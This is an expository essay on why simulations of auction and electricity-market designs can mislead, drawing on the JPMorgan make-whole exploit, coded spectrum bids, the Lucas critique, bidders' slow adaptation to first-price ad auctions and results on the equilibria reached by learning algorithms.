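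### JPMorgan and the make-whole payments

Ten years after the crisis, JPMorgan found a different set of gaps in California's rules. By then the ISO ran both a day-ahead and a real-time market, and its software chose which power plants to run. A selected plant could lose money if the market price turned out to be lower than its bid, so the ISO made up the difference with a "make-whole" payment. A plant that bid $50 per MWh when the market price was $30 would get an extra $20.

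FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes 12 ways in which JPMorgan's energy-trading company profited from such protections. The first involved two gas-fired units at Huntington Beach that were usually too expensive to run. In its bids for them, JPMorgan asked about $90 per MWh for the lowest output at which a unit could run reliably. This was the maximum the rules allowed and twice the unit's estimated cost. JPMorgan also offered to pay the ISO $30 per MWh to take any power above that output.

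The second part made the whole bid look cheap. One unit's minimum output was 91 MWh, for which JPMorgan asked $8,199, or about $90 per MWh. If the unit could produce another 130 MWh at minus $30 per MWh, the average price of all 221 MWh would be $19.45, well below the usual market price of $30 to $35, so the software would select the plant. The next day, JPMorgan bid slightly above the real-time price, and the ISO often told the plant to run at its minimum. JPMorgan received its full $90 per MWh as a make-whole payment and also kept its market revenue for the same energy.

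On 22 September 2010, one of two JPMorgan generating units earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382. Over about six months, the two units made a profit of $27 million, although they would have lost $7.6 million at market prices. A simulation of the day-ahead market alone would have left out the make-whole payments and shown JPMorgan selling electricity at a loss.

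Another strategy exploited the ISO's practice of planning one day at a time. JPMorgan bid minus $30 for the last hours of a day, and the software scheduled its plants to run at high output. For the first two hours of the next day, JPMorgan bid $999. The plants could not shut down instantly, so the ISO had to buy their power at $999 per MWh as they slowed down, when the market price was about $12. A tester could discover this strategy with only two bid levels if the simulation continued past midnight, but adding more levels would not help if each simulated day started afresh.

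The market operators' own monitors noticed JPMorgan's live bids and raised the alarm that led to FERC's formal investigation. FERC ordered that investigation in August 2011, 11 months after the first strategy began, although its enforcement staff had started investigating earlier. The operators made four emergency rule changes in 2011 and 2012, along with a fifth that they asked FERC to expedite. JPMorgan still started 10 of its 12 strategies while the enforcement staff were investigating. In July 2013, it agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in alleged profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

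Congress gave FERC broad powers against manipulation in 2005, in response to Enron's schemes. FERC argues that its ban has to be broad because no list of forbidden practices could be complete. A general ban can cover exploits that no tester has modelled, although the regulator still has to notice them.

### Messages in the last three digits

An exploit can also work by passing information across the boundary of the modelled game. In a US spectrum auction of 1996 and 1997, companies bid on hundreds of local licences at the same time over many rounds, and everyone could see each company's bids. Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz studied these bids in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (2002).

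The telephone company US West was competing with a smaller firm, McLeod, for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands of dollars, but US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had been about to win and that US West had not previously wanted. McLeod could tell from the last three digits why it was being outbid. It stopped bidding for Rochester and won back the Iowa licences at higher prices.

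In a standard auction model, those three digits are almost irrelevant, since $378 is about 0.1 per cent of the larger bid. A tester could allow bids in single dollars and still miss the exploit if the simulated rivals responded only to prices. Those rivals would also need to see who made each bid, recognise the number, and expect further retaliation if they ignored it. Cramton and Schwartz found that the small fraction of bidders who regularly used such coded or retaliatory bids won more than 40 per cent of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it.

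The designers knew that open bidding could help companies collude, but they chose it because it eases bidders' fear of the winner's curse. The FCC later made bidders choose from preset amounts, which stopped them from coding messages in the digits of their bids. But a company could still retaliate by bidding on a rival's licences, and the rival might well understand without a code.

### Ignored warnings and political compromises

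The California case could be read as a failure to listen, which better analysis would not have changed. George Backus, a consultant who built energy models, told the House Committee on Government Reform that he had described the dangers of deregulation to about 1,200 people from the western power industry in 1996. He also said he had told Pacific Gas and Electric that it would be bankrupt in four years. According to FERC, the company filed for bankruptcy on 6 April 2001. A week after the market opened, Gribik urged the PX to set up a team to look for flaws before traders used them, but nothing came of it. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Committee Staff Investigation of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission’s Oversight of Enron* (2002) criticises FERC for waiting nearly two years after the first allegations of abuse by individual companies before opening a formal inquiry.

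Some of the worst problems also came from political choices. The state fixed the prices that households paid and made the utilities buy in short-term markets, which left the utilities unprotected when wholesale prices rose. It was clear without a simulation that a company could go bankrupt by buying at $200 and selling at a fixed price far below that.

The witnesses had reasons to present themselves as ignored experts. Backus and Perot Systems had hoped to sell advice about the flaws, but the Los Angeles Times' *Perot Says Company Didn’t Profit From State Power Market* reports that no company they approached hired Perot Systems to provide it. Gribik himself said that Backus often overstated things.

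Cicchetti, whom Perot Systems had retained, made the opposite claim, that nobody in 1997 would have imagined megawatt laundering or the utilities' false forecasts. Backus's own e-mails cast doubt on the claim about forecasts. In May 1997 he suggested that Southern California Edison could order too much power from the PX, scare suppliers into raising their real-time prices, and then sell the excess into the ISO's real-time market. He thought the scheme could be worth more than $50 million to Edison. He told the hearing that the next step would have been to order far too little. So somebody had already thought of a buyer using its orders in one market to profit in the other, although a consultant's e-mail falls well short of a test that the designers could act on.

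The history of another flaw suggests that analysis can make a warning harder to ignore. Gribik noticed that a generator could deliver unscheduled power to the ISO's real-time market and submit a bid that set the price for it. In one version of the example in Perot Systems' slides, the generator sells 1,000 MWh at $10,000 each and collects $10 million in an hour. Gribik reported the problem to the programmers in May 1997. They told him that the designers already knew about it and had a solution, which had been overlooked. The new rules the ISO published at the end of October still contained the flaw. Gribik then worked out how a trader could exploit it and presented the strategy to the heads of the PX and, on 7 November, to the ISO. By his account, the ISO had fixed the problem by December.

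The repair received less scrutiny. Perot Systems said that the repair's effect on traders' strategies was unclear and that it knew of no study of the question. According to the slides, closing one gap may open others.

The people who gave the most relevant warnings had not found the exploits through simulation. Backus warned that traders could create congestion deliberately, which he knew from experience in Britain. His own model had no transmission lines and calculated results only once or twice a year. Gribik found flaws by reading the public rules of both organisations and asking what a trader could do with them. A red team that competes inside a simulator can find only the exploits that the simulator models, so at least some of its members need to work from the actual rulebooks, including those of neighbouring markets, and be free to propose moves that the program cannot yet represent.

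## Whether behaviour stays the same when the rules change

A seller who has held second-price auctions for years has a record of thousands of real bids. If she is thinking of switching to first-price auctions, she can run those bids through a program that applies the new payment rule. With this method, known as replay, she doesn't have to simulate bidders, but it assumes that people would have made the same bids under the new rule.

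A behavioural model is invariant if it stays correct when the rules change. The best-known argument that models fitted to past behaviour are not invariant comes from macroeconomics.

### The Lucas critique

In the 1970s, economists compared government policies by running large statistical models of the economy. The models' equations described how households spent and how firms invested and set prices, with numbers estimated from past data. To test a policy, an economist changed the policy variable, left the equations alone and ran the model forward. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that this procedure could not work:

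1. The equations describe people's decisions, and people choose what is best for them in their circumstances.
2. The best choice depends on what they expect to happen, including what the government will do.
3. A new policy changes what they have reason to expect.
4. A new policy therefore changes the equations themselves, and a simulation that holds them fixed is invalid.

In one of his examples, a producer sees the price of her product rise but can't tell at once whether all prices are rising. She puts part of the increase down to stronger demand for her product, so she makes more of it. Suppose that each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a per cent, and that everyone expects 2 per cent inflation. In years when inflation reaches 4 per cent, output will be 1 per cent above its trend. If a government then keeps inflation at 4 per cent to maintain the extra output,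 the gain will disappear once people expect that rate.

Lucas accepted that econometric models made good short-term forecasts, but denied that this was any evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. By the same reasoning, a simulator that closely reproduces last month's bids may have captured only how people bid under last month's rules.

In an auction, each bidder uses a strategy *β* to turn her value *v* into a bid, *b* = *β*(*v*). The best strategy depends on the payment rule, so a new rule gives bidders a reason to change *β*, while bids made under the old rule reflect the old *β*.

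### Replaying second-price bids

If the two bidders in the earlier example instead have values from 0 to 1, their truthful second-price bids earn the seller 1/3 on average. Replaying those bids under first-price rules gives an average of 2/3, which would suggest that switching doubles her revenue. But once the bidders shade their bids to half their values, her average revenue returns to 1/3, so the entire predicted gain is an error.

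The first results after the switch could still seem to confirm the prediction. If both bidders bid a fraction *k* of their values, first-price revenue averages 2*k*/3. If they have so far learned to lower their bids only to 80 per cent of value, the seller would earn an average of 0.53, 60 per cent more than before the switch.

Replay works when the new rule leaves the best strategy unchanged. Suppose the seller keeps the second-price format but adds a reserve price of 1/2, below which she will not sell. If only one bid exceeds the reserve, that bidder pays 1/2. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy, so replaying the old bids correctly predicts that average revenue will rise from 1/3 to 5/12. In a first-price auction, the same reserve would give bidders a reason to change their bids, so replay would fail.

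### Letting simulated participants re-optimise

The usual answer to Lucas is to model what people want instead of what they do, and to let simulated participants choose again under each set of rules. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* applied an early version of this idea to two existing models of the US economy, letting people's expectations respond to each policy it tested. Someone testing an auction would hold the bidders' values fixed and compute their best strategies under the new payment rule. In the two-bidder example, this gives the correct revenue of 1/3.

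The tester first has to infer bidders' values from their behaviour under the old rules. If those rules were second-price and bidders were truthful, their bids equal their values. With first-price bids, the tester has to work backwards from each bid to the value that would make it the best choice, which assumes that bidders were choosing well.

Re-optimisation also assumes that bidders adjust instantly and completely. The two-bidder example makes this look more reasonable than it is, because the best bid is half of one's value whether the rival still bids truthfully or has already learned to shade. With most other distributions of values, the best bid depends on how far rivals have adjusted, so each bidder has to keep adjusting as the others do.

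Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases. He thought outsiders could predict the response only if people understood the new rule, so policy makers who want to forecast what citizens will do must tell them what the new rule is. But some rules change without an announcement. PPC Land's *Amazon charged advertisers their full bid 79% of the time, FTC says* reports on a US Federal Trade Commission complaint alleging that, in Amazon's ad auctions, the share of clicks for which advertisers paid their full bid rose from 4 per cent in autumn 2020 to 79.1 per cent in 2024. An advertiser who believed she was in a second-price auction would have seen no reason to start shading her bids.

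### The switch to first-price advertising auctions

When someone opens a web page, an exchange may auction the advertising space on it before the page finishes loading. The bidders are mostly software companies acting for advertisers. For years these auctions used second-price rules. During 2019, the share run under first-price rules rose from 40 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, according to *Bid Shading in The Brave New World of First-Price Auctions* (Gligorijevic, Zhou and colleagues, 2020).

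Publishers switched auction formats at different times, which made it possible to measure how bidders responded. In *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021), Goke, Weintraub and colleagues studied four batches of publishers on one exchange, comparing the change in each batch's prices with the change at publishers that had not switched. If prices rose by 80 per cent at the publishers that switched and by 10 per cent at those that had not, this method would attribute 70 percentage points of the rise to the new rule.

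The method relies on the assumption that both groups' prices would have moved in parallel if nobody had switched. As a check, the economists used a synthetic estimator, which weights the comparison publishers so that their combined prices track those of the switching group before the change.

| Batch | Immediate price increase, simple comparison | Immediate price increase, synthetic estimator |
|---|---|---|
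| 1 | 73% | 43% |
| 2 | 34% | 25% |
| 3 | 41% | 25% |
| 4 | 63% | none |

Three of the four batches show a jump by either method, though its size is uncertain. The fourth batch's jump depends entirely on the choice of comparison. The comparison publishers were also exposed to the change. If advertisers moved money to them to avoid the higher prices, prices there would have risen too, and both methods would understate the effect.

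Prices then tended to fall back, particularly in the later batches. Goke and colleagues interpret this as bidders shading too little at first and then learning to shade more. Average prices alone are not enough to confirm this interpretation, because they would also fall if some bidders left.

### Individual bidders after three months

*Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (Alcobendas and Zeithammer, 2023) tests this explanation with individual bids from another platform, which switched all at once in early 2019. Prices at one large American website rose above the level predicted from sites in countries that had not yet switched, then returned to it after about five weeks. So far, this matches the gradual learning explanation.

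The researchers then followed 11 long-running advertisements from a month before the switch to three months after it. Four bidding companies had made 19 million bids to show these ads in the same position on the same site. On average, the bids fell by only about 5 per cent, while the price paid per showing rose by about 35 per cent and stayed high.

A small fall in bids could be the right response if competition had become tougher, so the researchers needed a test that allowed for the competition each bidder faced. They asked what the ad would have to be worth for the observed bid to be better than any lower one. Suppose a bid of 50 cents wins 10 per cent of the time and a bid of 40 cents would win 8 per cent of the time. For a bidder with value *x*, the higher bid is better only if

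0.10 × (*x* − 50) > 0.08 × (*x* − 40),

which means that *x* must exceed 90 cents. If her truthful bids before the switch averaged 70 cents, she is now bidding as if the ad had become more valuable. At a value of 70 she would do better with the lower bid, which gives an average gain of 2.4 cents per auction instead of 2.

By this test, the companies shaded too little on 8 of the 11 ads. They bid on the average ad as if its value had jumped by at least 30 per cent, and the gap showed no downward trend over the three months. Valuations might have risen for other reasons, so the researchers also tried a stricter test, using the highest weekly average before the switch as the ad's value. For seven of the ads, the value implied by the bids still exceeded that figure by 10 per cent or more in most weeks.

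These ads ran longer than most campaigns, and companies may pay less attention to an old campaign than to a new one. One company shaded enough on one of its ads and too little on others, which suggests neglect more than ignorance. Since the website's overall prices recovered, other bidders must have shaded more or bid less often. A simulation in which everyone re-optimised would therefore have been roughly right about average prices after five weeks, but wrong about these bidders.

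The finding also casts doubt on short live experiments. Google had tested first-price auctions on 10 per cent of its ad inventory for a few months before it switched. Alcobendas and Zeithammer argue that such a test is likely to badly overestimate long-run revenue, because it ends before bidders have adjusted.

Bidders adjusted partly by building new software. Gligorijevic and colleagues developed a program for one large bidding company that learned from past auctions how far to reduce, or shade, each bid. In live use it increased the surplus from shading by about 20 per cent compared with the company's previous formula. The program depended on exchanges telling every bidder, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. Some exchanges also offered to shade bids for advertisers. How fast bidders adapt therefore depends partly on details that a designer controls, such as what exchanges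 tell losing bidders.

### Nearly four years to settle

A few large companies with a lot of money at stake might adapt faster. *Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) studies such a case in the British electricity industry. To keep the grid's frequency close to 50 hertz, the operator, National Grid, has to be able to change some power stations' output within seconds. It used to pay a fixed price for this service, known as frequency response. From November 2005, owners instead named a price each month for each generating unit, and received that price whenever National Grid called on the unit.

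| Period | Average price per MWh |
|---|---|
| November 2005 to February 2007 | rose from £3.1 to £7.2 |
| March 2007 to May 2009 | fell to £4.8 |
| June 2009 to October 2011 | stayed between £4.3 and £5.1 |

Demand and the set of active stations changed little until the middle of 2009, so the economists attribute most of the movement to learning. At first some companies experimented, some copied others and some left their bids alone for months. Drax, the largest seller, hired a trader for this market in 2006, and its revenue from the market more than tripled within a year. After rivals undercut it in 2007, Drax lowered its bids. Late that year it raised them for exactly two months, found that nobody followed, and lowered them again.

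The market took three and a half to four years to settle at prices consistent with equilibrium. If a tester had calculated a price of £4.8 before the launch, that would have been a good long-run forecast, but 55 per cent too high for the first month and a third too low for the peak in February 2007. Prices started below their final level and then overshot it, whereas a simple picture of learning would suggest a steady approach.

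Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes compared the equilibrium model with learning models, in which companies predict rivals' bids from recent ones and keep re-estimating how strongly National Grid responds to price. The learning models predicted bids noticeably better in the middle period and about as well as the equilibrium model in the last. The last-period result supports equilibrium somewhat less than it seems to, because the economists had estimated costs by assuming that the companies' late bids were reasonable.

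They did not try to fit these models to the first period, because companies' experiments were too hard to explain with them. The available models are therefore least useful to a designer who wants to know what will happen just after a launch. Pakes, in NBER's *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, adds that when a market has several possible equilibria, the adjustment process may also affect which one it reaches.

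### School choice in Boston and New Haven

School admissions provide a comparison that involves no money. Many cities ask families to rank schools and then assign places by a fixed procedure. Under the "Boston mechanism", each school first admits children who ranked it first, and considers others only if it has places left. A family that ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find its second choice already full. Under deferred acceptance, every admission is provisional until the end, and a child with higher priority can displace one admitted earlier, so families lose nothing by listing their favourite school first.

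Akbarpour and colleagues (2022) studied New Haven, Connecticut, which replaced the Boston mechanism with deferred acceptance. Some of the city's pre-kindergartens let children stay on for elementary school without entering the central process. The researchers compared families who had such a guaranteed place with families who did not, before and after the change. Under the Boston mechanism, families with a guaranteed place were more likely to list popular, highly rated schools, since they had less to lose if they were rejected. The difference disappeared under deferred acceptance. If the city had tested deferred acceptance by replaying lists submitted under the Boston mechanism, it would have mistaken the other families' caution for a lack of interest in those schools.

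Re-optimisation would have been difficult too. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, which argues for Boston's 2005 reform, presents evidence that some parents paid close attention to how many places each school had, while others apparently did not. A family that ranked a moderately popular school first may have preferred it, or may have thought a more popular one too risky. A tester would have to know which parents were strategic before she could infer what they wanted.

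### Mixing in a little of the alternative

*Mechanism Redesign* (Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov, 2017) proposes a way to learn about a new auction without waiting for bidders to adapt fully to it. The seller collects bids, then picks at random which auction to run, usually the existing one, A, but with a small probability *ε* the alternative, B. Bidders don't know which one they are in, so they choose a single bid that suits the mixture.

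A website sells one advertising position, which gets 1 unit of clicks, and is thinking of adding a second that would get half as many. Two advertisers have values per click spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each pays its own bid for every click it receives. With one position, each advertiser bids half its value and revenue averages 0.33. With two, the loser still gets half as many clicks as the winner, so advertisers have less reason to bid high. In equilibrium, an advertiser with value *v* bids *v*²/(2 + 2*v*), and average revenue falls to 0.17. A replay of the old bids predicts that revenue would rise to 0.42, because the site would collect the same bids on more clicks.

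Now suppose the site offers two positions a tenth of the time. Average revenue is 0.31 with one position and 0.38 with two. Comparing these averages still gives the wrong ranking, because the advertisers chose their bids for a mixture that was nine-tenths auction A.

The site can use the bids to correct the error. In equilibrium, each advertiser raises its bid until the value of the extra clicks equals the extra payment. The site knows how many clicks each rank brings, so it can work out what values would justify the bids. Chawla and colleagues show that the site can skip that step by sorting the bids by size, multiplying each by a weight that depends only on the click rates in B and in the mixture, and adding up the results.

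With two bidders, equilibrium revenue is proportional to the difference in clicks between first and second place, which is 0.5 in B and averages 0.95 in the mixture. The site multiplies its average revenue from the mixture, 0.317, by 0.5/0.95 and gets 0.167, the correct figure for B.

In this small example, the site could have made the same calculation from A's bids alone. Mixing becomes important when there are more bidders. With ten advertisers and one position, those with low values almost never win, so they lose almost nothing by bidding carelessly, and their bids reveal little. If B has more positions, running it occasionally gives them a reason to bid carefully. A smaller *ε* disturbs the existing business less but makes the estimate less precise. The researchers prove that the part of their error bound that depends on *ε* grows only as log(1/*ε*). Cutting *ε* from 1 in 100 to 1 in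 10,000 doubles that part, whereas the error of an ideal split test, with separate equilibrium bids for A and B, would grow tenfold.

The method assumes that bidders are in equilibrium for the mixture, but they may have little incentive to reach that equilibrium. In the example, an advertiser with a value of 0.5 should lower its bid from 0.25 to about 0.23, but it loses less than 1 per cent of its expected gain if it doesn't. This has little effect on the estimate for B, which would be 0.18 instead of 0.17 if neither advertiser adjusted at all.

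The problem is more serious if bidders have not yet learned to bid well in auction A. The estimate is a weighted sum of bids, so if every bid is 30 per cent too high, the estimated revenue is too. A comparison of A with B would still hold in that case, because both estimates would be inflated by the same percentage. But the advertisements that Alcobendas and Zeithammer followed show that bidders can err by very different amounts.

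Chawla and colleagues' results cover auctions in which winners pay their own bids, or in which everyone pays, win or lose. They do not apply directly to the "generalized second-price" auctions that Google adopted for search advertising, or to a switch from second-price to first-price rules. The method also estimates only what B would earn once bidders had adjusted to it, so a seller deciding whether she can afford the switch would need a separate forecast for the months or years before then.

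## Which equilibrium is played, and whether play settles at all

When a tester lets simulated bidders re-optimise under new rules, they usually reach an equilibrium. Using that equilibrium as a forecast assumes that real bidders will also reach one, and that it will be the same one. Both assumptions can fail even in simple auctions.

### Several equilibria in one auction

Suppose A values a painting at 10 and B values it at 8, and each knows the other's value. Every row of this table is an equilibrium of the second-price auction.

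| A bids | B bids | Winner | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | A | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | B | 0 |

In the second row, A gets the painting for nothing and can't do better. B could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 8 to him. Regret is zero in all three rows, so a tester who checks only regret has no reason to prefer one to another. If A bids 10, any bid by B from 0 to just under 10 gives an equilibrium, so revenue can be anything in that range.

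Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, so theorists usually dismiss the last two rows. That makes sense for bidders who reason about the rules, but a program that learns only from results may never discover that strategy.

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) had two learning programs bid against each other in five million second-price auctions. The item was worth 1 to one program and 0.5 to the other. Both programs used "multiplicative weights", an algorithm that starts with equal weight on every possible bid, gives more weight to bids that would have earned more, and picks each bid at random in proportion to the weights. Truthful bidding would have given a price of 0.5, but the average price was about 0.27.

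The weaker bidder stops learning too early. Once the stronger one almost always bids above 0.5, the weaker one earns nothing no matter what it bids, so its weights stop changing. It keeps bidding across the whole range from 0 to 0.5, and those bids set the price. Kolumbus and Nisan contrast this with earlier work in which all the programs first bid at random for a long time and do learn to bid truthfully.

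*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, 2024) extends the result to every deterministic auction in which truthful bidding is optimal. The ratio of the bidders' learning rates can also change which equilibrium they reach, so a tester can get a different equilibrium from the same rules by changing a learning rate in the bidders' software.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

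Multiplicative weights is a "no-regret" algorithm. The term applies the idea of regret to a whole history of auctions:

1. After *T* auctions, take the rivals' bids as given and work out what each fixed bid would have earned if the bidder had used it every time.
2. Subtract what the bidder actually earned from the best of these totals. The difference is her regret.
3. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by *T*, shrinks to zero as *T* grows, whatever the rivals do.
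4. If every bidder uses such an algorithm, the long-run record of their bids approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of bids in which no bidder would gain on average by switching to one fixed bid. Nash equilibrium, the ordinary kind, is the special case in which bidders choose independently.

In an example from Kolumbus and Nisan, two bidders in a first-price auction both value the object at 1. Their bids always match and are equally likely to be 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, and a coin toss decides who wins. Each bidder gains 0.271 on average. The table shows what one bidder could earn by always bidding slightly more than one of these amounts.

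| Fixed bid just above | Chance of winning | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 0.46 | 1/2 | 0.27 |
| 0.64 | 3/4 | 0.27 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 |

No fixed bid would earn a bidder more than 0.271 on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The seller collects 0.46 on average, compared with 1 in a Nash equilibrium. A bidder who knew that both were about to bid 0 would bid 0.01 and be certain to win, but a coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no bidder gain by switching to the same bid on every occasion. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, prove that first-price revenue in a coarse correlated equilibrium can be as low as 26 per cent of the second-highest value, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it is never below that value.

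The guarantee also applies only to averages. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites learning rules whose averages converge even though play cycles or is chaotic from round to round.

Common algorithms often behave more predictably than the no-regret guarantee requires. No-regret learners can reach any coarse correlated equilibrium, but Kolumbus and Nisan's general method for producing one is contrived, because it has two programs follow a schedule fixed in advance, which each abandons if the other deviates. They also prove that, for a large class of ordinary algorithms, if play settles in a first-price auction, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays about the other's value. With values of 1 and 0.5, that price is about 0.5. In a second-price auction with the same values, the price is about 0.27, whereas a tester who assumed the usual equilibria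 would predict 0.5 for both auctions.

Revenue can be predictable even when bids never settle. When Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising positions, two bidders with equal values kept moving their bids up and down together. The seller received 31 per cent of the total value, close to the 33 per cent it would receive in the Nash equilibrium.

In *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) try to explain why learners do better than the theory promises. Their simulated bidders choose bids at random, with probabilities that depend on their value, and repeatedly shift these probabilities in the direction that most increases their expected payoff. They define a set of outcomes narrower than the coarse correlated equilibria and prove that these learners' average play ends up inside it. In their calculations,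 this set shrinks toward the Nash equilibrium as the permitted bids become more finely spaced, even for some distributions of values where the set of coarse correlated equilibria stays large. But they have shown this shrinking only numerically, for two bidders with the same distribution of values, and it is slow when values are tightly bunched.

### Two impossibility theorems

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no "uncoupled" learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. Bidders who don't know their rivals' values have to learn in this way. The theorem assumes that play changes smoothly, without randomness or memory of earlier play. It also requires the equilibrium to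 be stable in a strong sense, so that play returns to it after any small disturbance.

One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses at random with equal probability. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability changes, say to 51 per cent, while the other two stay at 50.
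2. Player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so he can't tell the two games apart.
3. If he is at 51 per cent and the others are at 50, he must therefore stay there in both games, because in one of them that is the equilibrium.
4. The same is true of each player, so nobody corrects a small error of their own.
5. An equilibrium can be stable in the required sense only if the players' self-corrections add up to a pull back towards it. Here they add up to zero, so some small disturbances must grow.

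The theorem has exceptions. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules converge in some families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Their later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that if players experiment at random and remember the last two rounds, uncoupled play can find an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, whenever one exists. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), a simple adaptive process also finds such equilibria in most large games that have them.

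Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the assumption that players ignore each other's payoffs. They still exclude randomness, and they require play to stop at every Nash equilibrium. They say play converges if some measure of distance from equilibrium keeps falling until play reaches equilibrium, and is equal for all equilibria that are connected to one another. They prove that no such rule converges in one variant of rock-paper-scissors. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of all possible strategies has no hole. If play always converged, it would pull that whole space onto the loop without tearing it, which is impossible.

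Games with a continuous loop of equilibria depend on exact coincidences in the payoffs, and almost all games lack such coincidences. For games without them, Milionis and colleagues themselves describe a rule that converges by picking an equilibrium and moving straight towards it. The players would have to compute the equilibrium first, so the rule is a poor model of learning. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture, so far without proof, that the real obstacle is computational and that no rule whose steps are easy to compute converges in every game.

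### What the difficulty of computing equilibria implies

In two-player zero-sum games, computers can find an equilibrium quickly, and every equilibrium gives the same payoffs. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, explains that neither is true of games in general. Finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class whose hardest problems have no known fast algorithm. Evidence suggests that even approximate equilibria are hard to find.

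If easily computed learning rules led quickly to equilibrium in every game, anyone could compute equilibria quickly by simulating the learners. So if PPAD problems are hard, no such rules exist. This result concerns the worst games, and many auctions are easy to solve. But if a tester needs weeks of computation to find an equilibrium, bidders are unlikely to be playing it in the first round.

Advertisers with a budget often let software multiply all their bids by a common factor and adjust it over time to control spending. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) prove in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* that, if PPAD problems are hard, no efficient way of adjusting these factors in repeated second-price auctions can guarantee that every bidder has low regret and stays roughly within budget, even if the auction platform coordinates all the bidders. In their simulations with only three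 bidders, standard algorithms cycled and every bidder's regret kept growing in proportion to the number of auctions. In such a market, a tester can't even assume that play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

### Learned equilibria in a spectrum auction

Even without a theorem that learning converges, a tester can run the learners and check the result. d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a clock auction, in which prices rise each round while bidders state how many licences they want. They wanted to know how the auctioneer should handle two bidders who try to reduce their demand at the same time.

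Their auction had one full licence and four partial ones, each with 60 per cent of the full licence's bandwidth. It started partway through, with both bidders asking for three partial licences, two more than the supply. Either might now want to swap two partial licences for the full one. Bidders can't increase their total bandwidth from one round to the next, so a bidder who gives up only one partial licence can't take the full one. If both try to swap, the auctioneer can grant only two of the four requested reductions. It can do so in two ways:

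- Drop-by-player: pick a bidder at random and grant both of that bidder's reductions, so that one bidder completes the swap.
- Drop-by-licence: grant individual reductions in random order. Two times in three, each bidder loses one partial licence and neither can take the full one.

The researchers generated 25 sets of bidder values, in which each bidder had between one and seven possible "types" with different values. They trained two learning algorithms ten times on each set under each rule, or 1,000 runs in all. They then removed the randomness from the learned strategies, which made it feasible to search the whole game for each bidder's best reply and add up the bidders' regret. Total regret was exactly zero in 904 runs. They discarded 24 runs in which it exceeded 0.1.

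When bidders had three or more types, the drop-by-licence rule could produce longer auctions with more revenue, but the licences went to bidders who valued them less. Bidders avoided trying to swap at the same time, so they kept competing as prices rose. With simulated bidders who simply asked for the best bundle at current prices, the rule raised less revenue than the alternative because it often left a licence unsold.

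The ranking also changed with a third bidder, when drop-by-player led to longer auctions and higher revenue. The extra bidder may not be the only cause, because d'Eon and colleagues also added a licence, changed the bidders' values and raised the price increment from 5 to 20 per cent. Regret also became harder to compute. They could compute it within an hour for only 46 of the 100 runs of their better algorithm, though it was at most 0.03 in those runs.

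Before training began, they also excluded games in which some bidder was too weak to win a licence in the best allocation at opening prices, auctions that would last more than 20 rounds with simple bidding, and two-bidder games that were too large for the algorithm to train on quickly. These exclusions are sensible for a demonstration, but they limit the results to short auctions between serious rivals. Leaving out weak bidders matters because they can raise the price that others pay even when they win nothing.

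The zero-regret check is strong evidence that the strategies form an equilibrium of the modelled game, but it can't show that real bidders would play that equilibrium. Some training choices also favoured certain equilibria. The learners received small rewards for straightforward bids, and one algorithm trained against opponents who acted at random 1 per cent of the time, to discourage equilibria that depend on perfect coordination.

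### What a designer can report

D'Eon and colleagues recommend reporting the range of outcomes across all the equilibria found. They advise against weighting equilibria by how often they turn up, since that depends on the learning algorithm. But a search may miss equilibria, so the true range may be wider than the one reported. Checking every combination of strategies, as Doraszelski and colleagues did for the broadcast incentive auction, avoids this problem only within a small menu of strategies. A full range can also be too wide to be useful, as in the second-price auction for the painting. To claim that one mechanism raises more revenue than another, a designer needs ranges that don't overlap, or a reason to expect similar equilibria under both.

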